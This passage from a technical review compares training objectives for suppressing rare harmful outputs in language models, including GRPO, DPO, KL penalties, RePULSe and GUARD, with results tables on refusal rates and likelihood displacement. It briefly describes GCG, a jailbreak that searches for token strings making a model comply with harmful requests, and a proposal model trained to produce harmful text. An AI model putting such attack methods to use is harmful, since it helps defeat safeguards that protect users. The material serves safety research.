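With a pass-or-fail reward and no baseline, rejected samples get zero reward and contribute nothing to the gradient. REINFORCE then trains only on accepted samples, which makes it filtered fine-tuning on the policy's own outputs. This explains why plain reward and forward KL have nearly the same rate in the two-output case.

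Developers usually set the baseline to the average reward because this makes the updates less noisy. The expected change in the harmful output's score is still −h(1 − h). But a safe sample now has an advantage (its reward minus the baseline) of h, while a harmful one has −(1 − h). As a result, a fraction 1 − h of the expected reduction, or 99.9% when h is 0.1%, comes from updates where the policy produces the harmful output.

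When GRPO draws 16 samples per prompt and each sample has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, 98.4% of the groups contain no harmful output. If all the safe answers in such a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. If they earn different rewards, the update changes their probabilities, and the probability of the harmful output changes only as a side effect.

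### On-policy sampling and negative gradients

To study what makes a training method effective, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sorted methods by whether they use samples from the current policy and whether they use a negative gradient, an update that directly lowers an output's probability. PPO and REINFORCE use both. DPO uses a negative gradient but usually trains on a fixed dataset. Fine-tuning on preferred responses uses neither.

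Tajwar and colleagues call both features mode-seeking, and support this with an analysis of a softmax with one free score per output. Such a policy can match its target exactly, so forward and reverse KL have the same optimum and differ only in the path training takes to it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a single reverse-KL step moves probability more selectively than a forward-KL step. If two outputs are both far too probable, for instance, reverse KL takes proportionally more from the likelier one than forward KL does. The theorem compares the raw divergences at the same learning rate, so it leaves out the factor β. It also assumes that the likelier output's probability exceeds the other's by at least a fixed amount, which limits what it implies about outputs that are already very rare.

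The first experiments used an artificial task with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and responses of ten tokens. The highest-reward responses were unlikely under the reference model in one version of the task and likely in the other. Training on fresh samples from the current policy helped in both versions, but much more when the highest-reward responses were unlikely. Among methods trained on a fixed dataset, IPO, a relative of DPO, did better than reward-weighted regression and fine-tuning on the best of several samples. The best-of-several method closed most of its gap with IPO when it included a term that lowered the probability of dispreferred responses.

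Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to control the length of their answers. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on preferred responses, and DPO with fresh samples did best. All the methods did about equally well when the reward favoured answers of average length. If this carries over to safety, a negative gradient should matter most when the reference model seldom gives the safe answer.

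Experiments on real preference data give more direct evidence about unwanted outputs. Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In both models, fine-tuning on preferred responses alone raised the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses. If each output had its own independent score, this could not happen to a dispreferred response that was absent from the data. But a language model's outputs share parameters, so training on one answer also raises the probability of similar answers. Fitting by likelihood may therefore make a harmful output more likely if it shares much of its wording with a good one.

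DPO widened the gap in probability between preferred and dispreferred responses in both models. In Mistral-7B the probability of preferred responses rose and that of dispreferred ones fell, but in Pythia-1.4B both fell. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because the responses often came from models of different ability, and that the larger model had more capacity to separate them. None of these experiments measured harmful outputs, since their rewards were answer length and a model of human preferences.

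### Searching for outputs that training misses

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses the sampling problem with a method called RePULSe. RePULSe trains a second language model, the proposal, to find low-reward outputs, and then lowers the policy's probability of producing them.

The proposal aims at its own target distribution, proportional to

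π(y) · exp(−k · r(y)),

where k is a positive constant. This is a tilted target with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours outputs that have low rewards but that the current policy might still produce, and it changes as the policy learns. At each step, the proposal generates several outputs for a prompt, and importance weights correct for its imperfect match to the target. The policy takes an ordinary REINFORCE step on its own samples and a second step that lowers the log-probability of the proposal's samples, multiplied by their weights and by a constant α.

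In the two-output case, the second step changes the log-odds of harm by −2α(s − h), where s is the share of harmful outputs in the proposal's target. If that target were entirely harmful, the change would stay near −2α however rare harm became, and h would shrink exponentially. With α = 0.1, h would fall from 10% to one in a million in about 60 units of time, compared with 500,000 for plain reward. With the exponential target, the change weakens once harm is rare enough. At k = 10 and a reward gap of 1, s falls below a half when harm is rarer than about one in 22,000, and the change then shrinks in proportion to h.

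Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that contained only outputs below a reward threshold, which should keep the push constant. In limited tests, it did worse than the exponential target. They suspect this is because the proposal learns nothing when none of its samples falls below the threshold, while the exponential target always moves it towards lower rewards.

The proposal is trained with forward KL because this should make it cover as many kinds of bad output as possible, but it can still collapse. With distributional policy gradient, if all the proposal's samples for a prompt happen to be identical, the update makes that output even more likely. The loss chosen instead has the same expected gradient, but a second term cancels the update in this case. It also gave better results on the larger models.

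An earlier version of RePULSe applied REINFORCE to the bad samples, with their average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of bad samples that scored above the average, and the policy soon learned to produce them. GRPO has the same weakness when every answer in a group is harmful, because the least harmful answer gets a positive advantage.

### What RePULSe achieved

The first test used DistilGPT2, a very small language model, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained it on a single prompt, "This man is a", and limited the output to two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly, without sampling.

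PPO and REINFORCE reduced the probability of harmful outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress, as the analysis predicts. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. However, RePULSe did not preserve variety in this test, which had no KL penalty. Its typical outputs at the end were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong KL penalty, typical outputs included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

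The next two experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with up to 100. The models trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful answers. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. Zhao and colleagues plotted the rate of bad outputs on held-out prompts against average penalised reward. In both experiments, RePULSe gave the best trade-off between the two when the rate of bad outputs was low.

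There has to be a trade-off near the optimum, because RePULSe is designed to make harmful outputs less likely than they are under the tilted target. If the policy served as its own proposal, the second step would on average amount to an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls. Two comparison methods test whether such a penalty is enough. One adds it to the reward, and the other draws the bad samples from the policy. RePULSe did better than both at low rates of bad outputs, which suggests that the learned proposal helps beyond the effect of the penalty.

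They also attacked the trained models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 sampled answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test used only ten requests.

RePULSe needs samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computing time of each step. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe's policy got half as many updates. The missing updates made little difference because training was nearly complete by then. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe could beat other methods given the same number of updates but did much worse than those given twice as many.

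How well the method scales is also uncertain. If the policy rarely produces harmful outputs to begin with, the proposal has few to learn from, so rare samples may again be a problem, this time in training the proposal. Developers would also have to protect the proposal, since it is trained to be harmful. The same reward model guides the search and determines which outputs count as bad, so RePULSe does not search for harmful outputs that the reward model overrates, and the main measurements do not count them.

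### Where DPO sends the probability

DPO has a negative gradient, and it doesn't need to search for outputs to push down because its dataset already contains rejected ones. If each output has a score that can change independently, a DPO step raises the preferred output's score, lowers the rejected output's score by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The preferred output always gains probability. If the rejected output was more likely than the preferred one, all the other outputs gain probability too.

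Suppose a refusal has a probability of 10%, the rejected harmful answer 60% and a second harmful answer 30%. Raising the refusal's score by 1 and lowering the rejected answer's score by 1 changes these probabilities to 34%, 28% and 38%. The total probability of a harmful answer falls from 90% to 66%, but the second harmful answer becomes more likely.

In language models the preferred output can lose probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs (relative to the reference model), so it can improve while both fall, as long as the rejected output falls faster. Other outputs then gain the lost probability, and Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

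They showed this in experiments with one prompt and one-token answers. They briefly fine-tuned each model, then used DPO to train it to prefer one answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the tokens that became more likely.

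A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A language model calculates a token's score by multiplying the token's vector by an internal vector that represents the text so far. Suppose the vectors are single numbers: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the internal number in the direction of their difference, +0.5. A move of that size lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. Real models have thousands of dimensions and adjust the token vectors as well. Even so, Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, a token gains more the better its vector aligns with the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors.

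For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they add up the model's internal vectors over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict these drops.

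Their main safety experiment trained two models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled them. DPO then trained the models on these pairs, with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
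|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These refusal rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. If every answer that is not a refusal counts as harmful, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 26% to 67%, although refusal was the only goal of training. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores.

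The negative gradient that should remove harmful outputs directly can therefore make them more likely when the rejected output resembles a safe one. This is consistent with a proof by Tajwar and colleagues that lowering the rejected output's probability also helps raise the preferred one's if the gradients of the two log-probabilities do not, on average, point in the same direction. Two similar refusals are likely to violate that condition.

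### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. DPO lacks this forward-KL term, which rewards the preferred answer's probability itself and not just its margin over the rejected answer's. Training on more varied, human-labelled answers avoided displacement altogether.

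Filtering discards most of the data, and later work tries to keep it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which retains the difficult pairs. With LLaMA-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, MixDPO achieved higher win rates than DPO with an added likelihood term. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the push against a rejected answer depend on the current probabilities of both answers in the pair. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small parameter changes that together raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's, so that pairs of similar answers can still be useful.

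*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty. DPO's loss is the same whether the penalty covers all outputs or only those in the dataset. The paper proves that when it covers only those in the dataset, the optimal policy gives each of them at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability, provided some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The limit is 1/e because each output contributes a term of the form x · log x, where x is its probability relative to the reference model, and that term is smallest at x = 1/e.

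The replacement function, (log x)²/2, is smallest at x = 1, where the output keeps its reference probability. In the resulting loss, the effective β rises as the preferred answer becomes less likely, which counteracts further decline in that answer's probability. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a summarisation dataset, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. Those tests measured the quality of summaries and general answers, not how often the model refused unsafe requests.

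## Training experiments in which a program checks every output

Training experiments are needed to measure how much the choice of divergence matters in a real, fully trained language model, because this can't be determined by analyzing single updates. The cleanest experiments use tasks where a program accepts or rejects every output, with rejected outputs standing in for harmful ones. Researchers can then specify the target exactly and change only the divergence.

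Wrong proofs are an imperfect stand-in for harmful outputs. A model usually writes a wrong proof because it cannot find a right one, whereas it may well be able to recognise a harmful answer. Wrong proofs are also common, while developers worry about harmful outputs with a probability of one in a million. Someone looking for a proof can benefit from one success in 256 attempts, but one harmful answer in 256 is a failure. When the program rejects a large share of a model's outputs, these experiments can show how much of that share each method removes and how much variety the model loses. They provide little evidence about rare outputs, and none about outputs that a faulty reward model overrates.

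### Proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their method, α-DPG, is distributional policy gradient with an α-divergence in place of forward KL. It fits the model to the filtered target, which contains only proofs that Lean accepts. They used about 10,000 theorems and kept 200 of them for testing. Each run had 200 updates, each using four proofs for each of 128 theorems.

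In the test, every model wrote 256 proofs per theorem. Pass@1 is the average share of proofs that Lean accepted, and pass@256 is the share of theorems with at least one accepted proof. Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the entropy of the tactics (the commands that make up a proof) and of the premises (the earlier results a proof uses).

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
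|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |

Both labels fit the results. Forward KL reduced the rejected share by about a seventh, from 44.7% to 38.2%, and kept nearly all the variety. Training at α = 0.999 reduced it by more than a third, to 28.3%, but the resulting model solved 13 fewer of the 200 theorems than the forward-KL model in 256 attempts. The drop in premise entropy is like going from an even choice among 63 premises to one among 13.

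The forward-KL model proves only three more theorems than the reference model at pass@256. Neighbouring settings also differ erratically, with pass@256 at 86.0% for α = 0.96, 81.5% for 0.97 and 83.5% for 0.98. The overall trend is clear, but a gap of a few points between two runs could be noise.

The average also hides gains and losses on individual theorems. Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many theorems easy that the reference model had solved only some of the time, but the resulting models stopped solving others. At α = 0.25, only three theorems went from solved to unsolved. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model produced the same proof all 16 times.

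The last row of the table complicates the case for choosing a divergence. GRPO with a strong KL penalty is a reverse-KL method, yet its results are close to those of forward KL on every measure. At β = 0.1, its tilted target fails only 0.45% of the time even on a theorem that the reference model solves in 1% of attempts, while the trained model failed 39% of the time. The filtered target never fails, so in all these runs almost all the rejected proofs come from the trained model's imperfect fit to its target.

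Adjusting the reward to favour the less probable accepted proofs had a similar effect to changing the divergence. GRPO with this adjustment reached 67.7% on pass@1 and 86.0% on pass@256, about the same as α = 0.9.

### How α changes the update

Apart from a constant factor, α-DPG gives each sampled proof the score

[p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1,

and then subtracts the average score of the other samples for the same theorem. A rejected proof has p(y) = 0, so it scores −1 whatever α is. The differences are all among accepted proofs:

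| Accepted proof | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes it ten times as often as the target | −0.9 | −0.002 |
| Policy writes it as often as the target | 0 | 0 |
| Policy writes it a tenth as often as the target | 9 | 0.002 |

At α = 0.999, accepted proofs all score about 0 and rejected ones score −1, which is an ordinary pass-or-fail reward shifted down by 1. At α = 0, an accepted proof that the policy produces too often scores almost as badly as a rejected one. Much of the update then goes into evening out how often the policy produces each accepted proof, and less into separating accepted proofs from rejected ones.

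The α = 0 run was not a pure test of forward KL, because Kruszewski and colleagues capped the score at 10. Without the cap, a proof 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the policy would score 999, and training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below. The cap weakens the strongest updates towards proofs the policy rarely produces. Those updates cause mass-covering behaviour, so the experiment may understate how much variety exact forward KL would preserve if training could optimise it.

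Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence rather than the target, but leave open whether it comes from misspecification or from the path that training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during a run, but did not test this. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would be at least part of the explanation.

They also warn that their low-α models, which keep more of the original variety, follow the checker less strictly. They consider this harmless for theorem proving but "more concerning" for attempts to align a model with rules of behaviour. A developer who relied on the forward-KL result for safety training would be accepting a share of rejected outputs ten percentage points higher than at α = 0.999.

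### Earlier experiments with four divergences

In a broader comparison in 2023, Go and colleagues tested forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, mostly on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. Jensen–Shannon measures how far the policy and the target each are from an equal mixture of the two. Unlike reverse KL, it stays finite when the target gives some outputs zero probability.

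The thirteen tasks included writing positive text, using a required word, mentioning women as often as men, summarising articles without inventing names and writing code that compiles. In the positive-writing task, a classifier gave each text a probability φ of being positive, and the target was proportional to π₀ · φ¹⁰. The factor φ¹⁰ gave a text with φ = 0.5 about a thousandth of the weight of a text with φ = 1.

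Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text in that task but lost variety. It reached the lowest reverse KL but did poorly on the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, with Jensen–Shannon doing best overall. Across tasks, forward KL generally gave high variety and weak adherence, reverse KL gave low variety and strong adherence, and Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise. The ranking stayed much the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

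The required words in the word tasks were "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", which the reference model used at rates from 1 text in 1,000 down to 8 in a million. Surprisingly, training with forward KL did worse than every other method, even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL itself. The objective cannot be at fault, because the other methods reached a lower forward KL.

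Go and colleagues suspect that noise causes the gap between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. At the start of training, a text containing "Wikileaks" is 125,000 times as likely under the filtered target as under the policy. Forward KL uses this ratio as the score, so the text scores 125,000 and every other text scores 0. The Jensen–Shannon score depends on the logarithm of the ratio, which gives about 11 for the text with "Wikileaks" and −0.7 for the others. A single text containing "Wikileaks" can therefore dominate a forward-KL update but not a Jensen–Shannon update. Larger batches reduced the noise but did not remove the gap.

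This weakness should matter much less for ordinary safety training, where most outputs are already acceptable. If the checker banned "Wikileaks" instead of requiring it, almost every text would be acceptable and would score about 1.000008 at the start. Forward KL would then have little noise from this source, but still only one sample in 125,000 would need rejecting. The noise returns for prompts that the reference model almost always answers harmfully, because safe answers to them are rare.

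To test whether these patterns depend on misspecification, Go and colleagues also used a target model with the same architecture as the policy, so a perfect fit was possible. Forward KL still lagged behind with noisy updates. The policy trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy early, then recovered and spread over the rest of the target. At least in this case, the collapse was a stage of training, and a developer who stopped early would have mistaken it for the final state.

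In the word tasks, reverse KL had lower entropy than the other methods, but Go and colleagues found no significant difference in sentence diversity. In the task on mentions of women and men, reverse KL matched the requested proportions best.

### Using the checker after training as well

Kim and colleagues accept that a policy fitted with forward KL still produces outputs the checker rejects, and they remove these afterwards. Their method, GUARD, trains a policy towards the filtered target, then samples from the policy until the checker accepts an output. The training mainly saves time, since rejection sampling from the reference model would give the filtered target exactly but might need hundreds of attempts per output.

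In the first experiment, Gemma-2B had to include the string "amazing" in a 30-token text. In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received a gloomy opening and had to write an ending that a classifier rated as strongly positive.

| Task | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Attempts per accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 2.4 |
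| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 3.3 |

These are large improvements, but the trained policies still failed the check 58% and 69% of the time. In the first task, rejected outputs contribute 0.88 (−ln 0.416) to the forward KL, and wrong proportions among accepted outputs contribute another 0.63. Without the final check, such a policy would be a very unreliable filter.

GUARD's accepted outputs were nearly as varied as the target's. Kim and colleagues measured how much groups of outputs repeated each other's five-word phrases, so lower scores mean more variety. In the first task, the score was 0.032 for the target and 0.040 for GUARD. When they instead prompted the reference model to use the word "amazing" and discarded the failures, the score was 0.156. Those texts tended to use the word near the beginning and say little about any particular subject. In the story task, the scores were 0.337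 for the target, 0.344 for GUARD and 0.554 for prompting.

Another method was to force the word "amazing" into the last position whenever the model had not already used it. This satisfied the checker every time, but the forward KL from the target was 6.06, almost the same as the untrained model's 6.07. All of the divergence now came from wrong proportions, because far too many texts ended in "amazing".

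In the same experiments, the source of the samples affected how much rejected output remained, even when the target and the divergence were the same. Kim and colleagues minimised forward KL in two ways, by filtered fine-tuning on samples from the reference model and by distributional policy gradient on samples from the current policy. In the "amazing" task, filtered fine-tuning had only about 1,840 accepted texts to learn from out of 800,000 samples, and its progress stalled. The policy-gradient version found more accepted texts as it improved and ended closer to the target. It did best when it began with texts from the prompted model, which contained "amazing" far more often.

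Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD to block harmful answers, but they did not test this. GUARD would have to run the checker on every answer, and any harmful answer the checker missed would still reach the user.

### Why studies of the KL penalty disagree

Other researchers have kept the policy gradient but changed the direction of the KL penalty between the trained model and the reference model. They disagree about which direction is better.

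In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) favour the mass-covering direction. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the reference model attempt each training problem eight times. On problems it usually solves, training keeps the policy close to the reference model with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon term. On the rest, the policy learns from the reward alone. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics, which this training did not include. A query passes if it produces the right result.

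| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 samples | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 samples | Mathematics, several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

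On Bird, the task the model trained on, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally. Forward KL does better on the other tasks, where it preserved abilities that GRPO and the reverse penalty damaged. It might similarly help safety training by making a model less likely to lose good behaviour outside the training prompts, but this experiment does not measure that.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* favours the reverse KL direction. Its method, FRPO, modifies GRPO by basing each token's penalty on the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model from that token to the end of the answer, because each token affects everything the model writes after it. The comparison of directions used only Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model trained on mathematics, and allowed 16 attempts per problem.

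With the K3 estimator, the reverse penalty did better on five of six benchmarks, with an average success rate of 52.4% against 47.8% for the forward penalty. Subtracting a rough baseline from the penalty to centre it changed the averages to 47.9% for reverse and 46.4% for forward. On MATH500, the reverse penalty went from nine points ahead to seven behind. Because the results depend this much on an implementation detail, they are weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's direction.

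The two "forward KL" penalties also cover different sets of outputs. DPH-RL samples one more answer to each easy problem and, only if that answer is correct, stores it, keeps the problem in the penalised set and trains the policy to reproduce the answer. FRPO's forward penalty covers everything the reference model might write, so it protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

DPH-RL and FRPO also differ in where their samples come from. DPH-RL uses stored answers, while FRPO estimates forward KL from the policy's current outputs. Suppose the probability of a stored correct answer has fallen to one in a million under the policy. DPH-RL raises that probability whenever the answer comes up in training. FRPO will probably never sample the answer, so it loses most of the practical benefit of mass-covering.

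Neither study tests the fitting divergence, because both use the policy gradient to fit the reward and add a penalty to it. DPH-RL comes closer, since its forward term amounts to filtered fine-tuning on the easy problems, but it also changes which problems receive which kind of training, and this has a large effect of its own. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both parts of the Jensen–Shannon version, success on Bird with 16 samples rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, while success with one answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. Switching between forward and reverse KL changed both success rates on Bird by less than half a percentage point.

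How a penalty enters the training also matters, even when its direction stays the same. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 63.9% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition within 16 attempts after training with FRPO, compared with 51.3% after training with GRPO and its usual token-by-token penalty. When the KL was added to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, training collapsed in all three models tested.

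### Distribution matching in 2026

Some newer methods try to add mass-covering behaviour to GRPO without sampling from the full target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose DMPO in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. It compares probabilities only within the group of answers GRPO has already sampled. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(reward/temperature). DMPO computes the policy's share for each answer from the answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two shares to the usual GRPO loss.

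The experiments used optimisation puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A program checks whether each solution obeys the rules and compares its quality with that of a standard solver's solution. Invalid solutions count as zero in the quality score.

| Task | Method | Invalid solutions | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in text | GRPO | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| Puzzles in text | DMPO | 14.7% | 43.9% |
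| Puzzles with images | GRPO | 44.3% | 38.4% |
| Puzzles with images | DMPO | 38.1% | 43.1% |

DMPO both reduced the share of rejected solutions and improved the accepted ones, so the trade-off in the Lean experiment is not inevitable. It also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. Combining the matching term with the GRPO loss seems to matter, because on the image puzzles the matching term alone gave 42.9% invalid solutions and a quality score of 38.5%, hardly better than GRPO alone.

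Mass-covering is a doubtful explanation for the gain. Li and colleagues present the squared difference as a stable substitute for forward KL, but swapping the two distributions doesn't change it, so it has no forward or reverse direction. It also cannot restore a solution missing from the sampled group.

Because DMPO uses average log-probability per token, a small difference in reward can require a very large difference in probability. Suppose two answers of 400 tokens differ in reward by 0.1, and the temperature is 1. To match the target shares exactly, their average log-probabilities must differ by 0.1 per token, or 40 in total, which makes the better answer e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as likely as the other. DMPO's target gives equal probability to answers of equal reward and length, but it is extremely concentrated when rewards differ. This may explain why the DMPO policy had lower entropy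 than the GRPO policy, when a method that simply spread probability more widely would be expected to have higher entropy.

IPS-GRPO, the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the fraction of the sampled group that has the same outcome. In a group of 16 samples, the reward for an outcome that appears 8 times is doubled, and the reward for one that appears once is multiplied by 16. This counteracts the policy gradient's tendency to reinforce outcomes that are already common.

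In the first test, the policy moves step by step on a grid and chooses where to stop. On the two-dimensional grid, four separate regions shared the highest reward. GRPO and FlowRL, which fits a reward-based target by reverse KL, each collapsed onto one region. IPS-GRPO found all four, and its distance from the target was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two methods. With four dimensions and 16 high-reward regions, the gap was much smaller, with distances of 0.00037 and 0.00052 respectively.

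## Training experiments that measure harmful outputs

Recognising a harmful answer usually takes a judge, which in most experiments is another language model, whereas a program can check a Lean proof. Most experiments that count harmful answers compare complete training methods, so they change the direction of the KL along with several other things. A few recent distillation studies change only the direction, and their results differ on which direction leads to less harm.

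### Comparisons of whole methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, took a LLaMA-7B model that had learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. ORPO maximises the likelihood of the preferred answer and adds a term that favours it over the rejected one. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks one of 16 answers from the unchanged supervised model. The table gives, for each method, the share of harmful requests that the model answered with inappropriate or hazardous information at a sampling temperature of 1. Of the datasets in the table, only PKU-SafeRLHF also supplied training data.

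| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (2,465 prompts) | BeaverTails (700) | DataAdvisor (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The supervised model is a poor test of likelihood training because its data contained no safety examples, while the other methods' data did. Comparing ORPO with DPO is a better test, since ORPO has a likelihood term and both used the same data. ORPO produced far more harmful outputs than DPO on the two unfamiliar test sets. But ORPO also has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and its learning rate was eight times DPO's, so the likelihood term may not be the cause.

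The judge, LLaMA-3.1-70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the cases they checked for harmful compliance. That is accurate enough to distinguish 58% from 11%, but DPO's 1.5% on the first test set is about the same as the judge's 1.6% disagreement rate.

With best-of-16 sampling, a surprisingly high 73.9% of DataAdvisor requests still got harmful answers. If the supervised model had a 91.3% chance of answering each request harmfully, all 16 answers would be harmful for only 23% of requests. So either most requests produced almost no safe answers to choose from, or the reward model often scored a harmful one highest. PPO training against the same reward model lowered the harmful rate to 2.0%.

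Other studies rank the methods differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on harmful requests in four languages and tested it in ten, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the MultiJail test set, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 21.7% to 17.1% after supervised fine-tuning and to 19.5% after DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two methods were nearly equal, at 19.0% and 18.9%, down from 22.1%. But in Javanese, which was not among the training languages, the harmful rate on MultiJail rose from 19.7% to 35.9% after supervised fine-tuning and to 23.2% after DPO.

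DPO can also make a model less safe when it already refuses well. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) includes a DPO baseline trained on equal parts helpfulness and safety preferences. It lowered the average harmful rate across seven safety benchmarks from 2.9% to 1.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 5.3% to 4.4% in Llama-3.2-3B. It raised the rate from 4.6% to 8.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.8% to 15.8% in Llama-3-8B. The increases could come from likelihood displacement or from the half of the data that rewarded helpfulness.

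DPO sometimes has no visible effect on a model's answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, all before supervised safety training. In one, which used DPO with β = 0.1, the reward margin reached 1.0 and the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the answers it generated did not change, even on the training prompts.

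DPO's formula shows how this can happen. A margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the refusal was a billion times less likely than the harmful answer before training, it is still about 45,000 times less likely afterwards.

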